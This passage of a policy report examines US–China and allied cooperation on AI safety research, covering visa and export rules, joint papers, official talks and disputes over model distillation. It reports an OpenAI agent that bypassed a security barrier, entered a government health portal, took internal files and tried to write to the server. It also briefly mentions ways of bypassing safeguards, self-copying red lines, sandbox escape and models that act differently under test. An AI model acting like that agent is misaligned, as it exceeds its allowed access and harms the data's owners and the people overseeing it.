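The administration withdrew its request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American developers could again give the institute early access. A company may also choose to withhold a model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that British officials saw Anthropic's reported decision as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among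 US technology companies.

It is unclear whether the reversal is permanent. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published the day after that report, still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. A University of Surrey press release on a paper about the June suspension recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Britain could invoke such a guarantee in a dispute, although Washington would probably insist on an exception for national security.

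### Measured effects on researchers

Visa and vetting figures are the most direct evidence of refusals. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that this could block 3,000 to 5,000 new students a year. The State Department recorded 1,964 refusals on this ground in the 2021 fiscal year. The pandemic disrupted travel and some students presumably never applied, so the lower number does not show that the estimate was wrong.

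The Guardian reported that Britain's academic vetting scheme rejected 1,104 scientists and postgraduates in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Part of the increase came from the scheme's expansion in 2021 to cover researchers as well as students. Neither country's figures separate AI safety from other subjects.

Researchers may also abandon projects that no rule forbids. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between late 2021 and early 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, and those who had thought about leaving may not have left.

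Jia and colleagues used a stronger design, comparing American life scientists who had worked with partners in China to those whose foreign partners were elsewhere, before and after the National Institutes of Health began investigating undisclosed Chinese ties in 2018. The first group's productivity fell relative to the second's. Because both groups had foreign partners, a general disruption of international science cannot easily explain the gap. The result may not carry over to AI, where researchers depend less on federal grants and can often work together through public code. The number of AI safety projects that have been dropped is unknown.

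### The security case and its critics

Some of the threats are well documented. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found in 2018 that China's armed forces had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study or work abroad since 2007, and that some had hidden their military affiliation. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files about Google's AI supercomputers while working secretly with Chinese companies.

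These cases support different measures. Checking affiliations could catch a military scientist who lists a fictitious college. It would have done little to stop Ding, an employee with authorised access, but better monitoring inside the company might have stopped him sooner. Neither case is a good reason to stop an openly identified Chinese academic from co-writing a paper on public models.

Critics say that enforcement has often targeted people because of their origin. Under the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecutors charged several academics over undisclosed ties to China. Some of the cases failed. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen of MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. When the department ended the programme, it denied bias but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.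 Losing scientists also harms US security, because those who leave take their knowledge with them.

Vague rules also lead organisations to do more than the law requires. After BIS put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. Chinese scientists protested, and IEEE lifted the ban within days, once the Commerce Department clarified the rules. A small conference without lawyers in Washington might have kept such a ban for years.

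The critics are more persuasive about secrecy and nationality than about disclosure. Asking all applicants, regardless of nationality, to name their foreign funders places little burden on honest researchers and gives universities the facts they need to decide fairly.

### Whether safety research is exempt

None of the main rules in these four jurisdictions exempts a project just because it aims to make AI safer. The American exclusion depends on publication, while the European and British exemptions depend on whether the research is basic or its results are public. Canada's funding rule depends on the technology and the researchers' affiliations. A project to make language models more robust advances machine learning, so Canadian funders could refuse it on the same grounds as a project to make them faster.

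Once a US team decides to keep a way of defeating safeguards secret, as the Network's Canadian member has proposed, the exclusion no longer covers it, and sharing the method with a foreign colleague may become a regulated export. The American test would therefore create fewer legal worries for a less careful team that planned to publish everything.

Export controls on cybersecurity technology include a narrow exemption that could serve as a model. Controls agreed among more than 40 states cover technology for developing intrusion software, but since 2017 they have excluded information exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Specialists had warned that without this exclusion they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a security flaw in its own product.

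Governments could write a similar exemption for reports of failed AI safeguards. It would have to specify who may receive the reports, since a description that helps a developer repair a model also helps an attacker. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that scores each method of bypassing safeguards by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Low-scoring reports could go to any recognised institute, and high-scoring ones only to the developer and a few approved testers. Judging by Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that led to the June order would have scored low on how much it added to existing tools.

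## Cooperation between the United States, China and their partners

American and Chinese scientists were publishing joint papers on AI safety long before their governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024. Most of the practical cooperation still happens among scientists. The governments have agreed to exchange views and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not published a shared test, dataset or definition from their talks.

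### Joint papers

US and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American authors, and it still held that position in 2022, the last year with complete data. Even so, most American papers on AI safety have no foreign author.

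A more recent count by WIRED magazine covers AI in general. It found that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions in 2025, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The number rose slightly while the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, so joint work seems to have held fairly steady. The count doesn't separate out safety research, and it isn't directly comparable with the earlier data, which cover only papers with at least one American author.

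Bucknall and colleagues warn that their figures include some papers more than once. Suppose that, of 100 American papers, 12 have a Chinese co-author and 10 have a British one, with 3 papers in both groups. The shares for China and Britain add up to 22%, but only 19 papers have a co-author from either country.

Counts of this kind also depend on where authors work, not where they come from. A paper by a Chinese student at Stanford and her American supervisor is therefore not counted as joint. Company papers are even harder to classify. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in Beijing, introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper AI models. A count might record their paper as American, Chinese or joint, depending on its rules.

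The counts also leave out cooperation without co-authorship. WIRED found that 106 of the 2025 papers with Chinese authors relied on Llama, an American family of open-weight models, and that 63 papers with American authors used Qwen, a Chinese one. A researcher in Boston can test Qwen's safeguards and publish their weaknesses without contacting Alibaba, its developer. This may benefit safety as much as a joint paper would. Since a paper can take a year or more to appear, the figures for 2025 also partly reflect decisions researchers made in 2024, before several of the newer restrictions.

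### Unofficial talks among scientists

Scientists from the two countries also meet to discuss what their governments and companies should do. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others started in 2023. Participants speak for themselves, so they can discuss a proposal without committing a government to it. Diplomats call such meetings "track two", to distinguish them from official talks between governments, or "track one".

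At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for international funds to pay for independent research on safety and verification. A group that met in Shanghai in July 2025 asked developers to provide evidence that their systems are safe before deploying them.

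These statements are coordination rather than joint research, since nobody at the meetings runs a joint experiment. Their effect on research is hard to measure, but they may have made later work easier, since Bengio and Yao now both sit on the committee for the Singapore Consensus. Most attendees already take extreme risks from AI seriously, so their agreement is a poor guide to what the average engineer in either country thinks. The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit behind the dialogues, also employs two people who co-wrote the study by Bucknall and colleagues, which found some areas of cooperation fairly safe. The organisation has a stake in that finding, though this is no reason to dismiss the study.

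Singapore has become a convenient place for this kind of contact. Chinese citizens have been able to make short visits without a visa since 2024, and Americans don't need one either. Meeting there avoids both US visa refusals and Chinese warnings against visiting the United States. Singapore's government also holds regular technology talks with both powers and doesn't compete with them to develop the most advanced models. Contact is also easier because the Singapore Consensus leaves out policy, so its contributors don't have to take a position on export controls.

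A serious weakness of unofficial meetings is that Chinese institutions may hesitate to go further without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made this point at an event described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He argued that even a limited official dialogue matters because it shows Chinese participants that their leaders approve.

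### Official talks since 2024

The table lists the main official meetings and what they contained for researchers.

| Meeting | Participants | Research content | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | US technology officials; Chinese diplomats and ministry officials | Technical risks of AI, among other topics | Separate accounts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | None | Agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
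| Beijing, May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | None known | A plan to hold government talks on AI |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Finance and trade officials | AI discussed, without published details | Short statements |
| Washington, September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | Two versions of the agreement |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Human control of AI | Separate accounts |

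The American and Chinese delegations brought different kinds of expertise to the talks in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, who worked on technology policy at the White House and the State Department, led the American team. The Chinese team included people from science and industry ministries, but its leader, Yang Tao, was a specialist in relations with the United States who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Both governments said they had discussed the risks of AI. The Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their industry. The two delegations held no second round of talks under President Biden.

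The US and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to resume government talks, a step that Fudan University (2026) saw as bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The first talks followed in September, but as part of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) lists Vice-Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as the leading participants. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

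These officials are more senior than the delegations in Geneva and can probably get decisions made faster, but none of the three is a specialist in testing AI models. Including AI in trade talks also means that a trade dispute could disrupt cooperation on AI, as happened when the United States suspended its technology deal with Britain over a trade dispute. The current US–Chinese trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

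### The Washington agreement and its two versions

During Xi's state visit a few days later, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official texts. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says its next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council calls it an "AI Dialogue" and mentions a meeting "in November 2026".

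President Trump ordered his government that month to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the American text covers ordinary AI as well as systems more capable than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it. If the governments differ over the name of the subject, they will need to be careful with harder terms such as "incident".

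Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what a warning should contain. A recent case illustrates the difficulty. According to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data in June bypassed a security barrier, entered a government health data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly in September. If an American agent did this to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by US intelligence. A warning could prevent that mistake, but only if the company noticed what its agent had done and the US government considered it serious enough to report.

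Researchers could contribute a common severity scale and a list of the records an investigator needs to tell a malfunctioning agent from a human hacker. Both belong among the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues considered relatively safe to share. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, similarly proposed agreeing on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report. It adds that without reports there will be no collection of cases from which to learn how risks develop. On this view, the channel would be useful for research as well as for emergencies, but only if the governments let scientists see the cases afterwards.

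The same commentary says that the negotiators were short of time in September and left specific problems for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) likewise found no major breakthrough at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, told CCTV News that, as he understood it, the incident channel was already operating. Neither government's text describes how the channel works.

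### Whether technical talks have taken place

On 10 November Bessent gave the clearest description so far of what researchers might discuss. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is a modest goal, since each side could explain how it checks an automated grader or records a test, without handing over dangerous questions or access to a model.

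The leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later. In the official Chinese account, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, and Trump names super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account mentions no session of the AI dialogue.

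Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account has only the general sentence about human control and does not mention military decisions. The two accounts are compatible, but without a joint text nobody can check exactly what China accepted.

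*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri published in Caixin on 24 November, still described the dialogue's next session as scheduled for that month. No public record shows that technical specialists from the two governments have met under the new dialogue, though they may have met privately. The only documented official exchanges devoted to AI are the meeting in Geneva and the discussion during the New York trade talks, and neither produced a published method or finding.

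A technical session would also need suitable participants. In the United States, CAISI already tests models. China has no single equivalent, but since February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association has connected several Chinese universities and laboratories and represented them abroad. If staff from these bodies met regularly, they could continue comparing methods even during tariff disputes. The leaders will have another chance to approve such meetings in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

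### Larger groupings

Other countries can join several international bodies concerned with AI, but few of these bodies produce research.

| Body | Participants | Does it carry out research? | Does it fund research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU; the United States but not China | Yes, its members test models together | It has no common fund; members pay for their own work |
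| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Not its declared main purpose | Unclear |
| Accord on safeguarding AI technology | Nine governments | No, it concerns protection | No research fund is known |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | It reviews existing research | No |
| UN dialogue on AI governance | All UN member states | No | No |

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and 29 countries, not including the United States, founded it a year later. China says the organisation is meant to promote innovation, help poorer countries use AI and coordinate governance, any of which could involve research. For example, a programme that trained engineers from member states to test models in their own languages would soon produce useful results. But the organisation is only a few months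 old, and its statements of purpose are weak evidence of what it will fund.

The nine-government accord of November 2026 has the opposite emphasis because it is meant to safeguard AI technology. A laboratory in one member country may be more willing to lend an unreleased model to a laboratory in another if it trusts that laboratory's security. But the same safeguards could make members more cautious about working with anyone outside the group, including scientists whose projects involve nothing sensitive.

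The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025 to assess published evidence on non-military AI each year, without recommending particular policies. No more than two members may share a nationality. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Both American and Chinese scientists belong to the panel despite the American vote, so it could give researchers from both countries a shared account of the evidence, but it can't fund research to fill the gaps it finds. The Assembly also set up an annual dialogue among governments, with the first session planned for Geneva in July 2026.

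Only the Network has a record of joint testing, and it is the body China is least likely to join. A technical exchange between the United States and China could partly make up for China's absence if both sides used the same scoring and logging rules. Singapore's institute could then compare results from the two countries without either having to join the other's organisation.

### The dispute over distillation

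A disagreement about copying models makes even harmless exchanges harder. To distil a strong model, a developer might send it a million questions and use the answers to train a smaller model. This is usually much cheaper than producing equally good answers independently. Companies routinely distil their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from distilling theirs to build competing systems.

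In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI (unrelated to Singapore's testing program of the same name), of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters, 2026).

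Distillation is a standard technique and not illegal in itself, so its use alone doesn't prove wrongdoing. But companies are also accused of breaking terms they had accepted or hiding who they were. Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. One US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several.

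Safety researchers face a difficulty because testing a model can look similar to distilling it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the smallest alleged campaign, with just over 150,000 exchanges, to DeepSeek. The French cybersecurity prompts in the Network's second exercise produced about 130,000 answers. A developer that looked only at volume could hardly tell an honest evaluation of that size from the campaign attributed to DeepSeek.

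The content of a user's questions gives clues about whether they are evaluating a model or distilling it, which means training another model on its answers. An evaluator wants to see where the model fails, whereas someone distilling it often wants its best reasoning on a wide range of tasks. But a thorough safety test also covers many tasks, and a dishonest tester could keep the answers for training. Developers could reduce the problem by giving recognised institutes registered accounts with agreed limits, in return for a promise to delete the answers after scoring. A Chinese university would have to accept more supervision than it would like, while an American company would still run some risk that the university broke its promise.

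### How much to attempt

Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favours narrow technical talks. At the Brookings event he suggested that the two countries compare ways to evaluate loss of control, to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and to build "sandboxes", isolated computing environments that a model cannot escape. Neither country would have to accept binding limits first. Chan similarly recommended that each side start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and share more as the arrangement proves useful.

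James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model at this stage. He cited differing views of the risks and a lack of the data such negotiations require. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. His argument supports starting with research, since a later agreement would need better measurements, among other things.

Carnegie researchers who favour narrow talks also reject offering China advanced chips in return for safety commitments. The strongest reason is that chips keep working after delivery, while a government can withdraw a safety promise or break it unnoticed, and methods for checking such promises are immature. One drawback is that a lack of chips may prevent some Chinese scientists from studying the largest models. But partners could offer them supervised access to a particular machine and end that access if someone misuses it.

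Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that the United States and China can cooperate on AI safety despite their distrust. The American and Soviet measurements of nuclear tests in 1988 offer some support. The argument works best for exchanges that help each side even if the other cheats. For example, an American laboratory that learns of a sandbox flaw from a Chinese laboratory can repair its own sandbox whether or not the Chinese laboratory has done the same. But a country that keeps a promise to delay a dangerous model may fall behind if the other does not.

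US officials are more willing to talk than to accept common rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A year later, Trump resisted new curbs when Xi urged safeguards at the White House, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This position still leaves room for research, because comparing test methods obliges nobody to regulate. Bessent has promoted exchanges on testing while insisting that a technological lead is America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

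That lead has shrunk. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year. Those who want to protect the remaining lead can take this as a reason for more secrecy. But it also means that an accident or a successful attack is now nearly as likely to involve a Chinese model as an American one, so Americans have more to gain from safer Chinese models. Benchmarks may understate the gap, but it would have to be much larger to make Chinese safety practice irrelevant abroad.

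Many smaller states are more immediately concerned about whether they will have the computers, models and trained people to do any of this work themselves. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building such capacity, and the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors. China had earlier co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Both resolutions predate the current US administration, but they suggest that the two rivals can agree more easily on helping poorer countries than on limiting their own developers.

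Kenya or Malaysia would benefit more from a small computing cluster and staff who can run a test without outside help than from a seat at another annual dialogue. The United States, China or the wealthier members of the Network could pay for these. A state that depends on one supplier for both its models and its staff training may find it awkward to publish that supplier's failures, so it has good reason to accept help from more than one.
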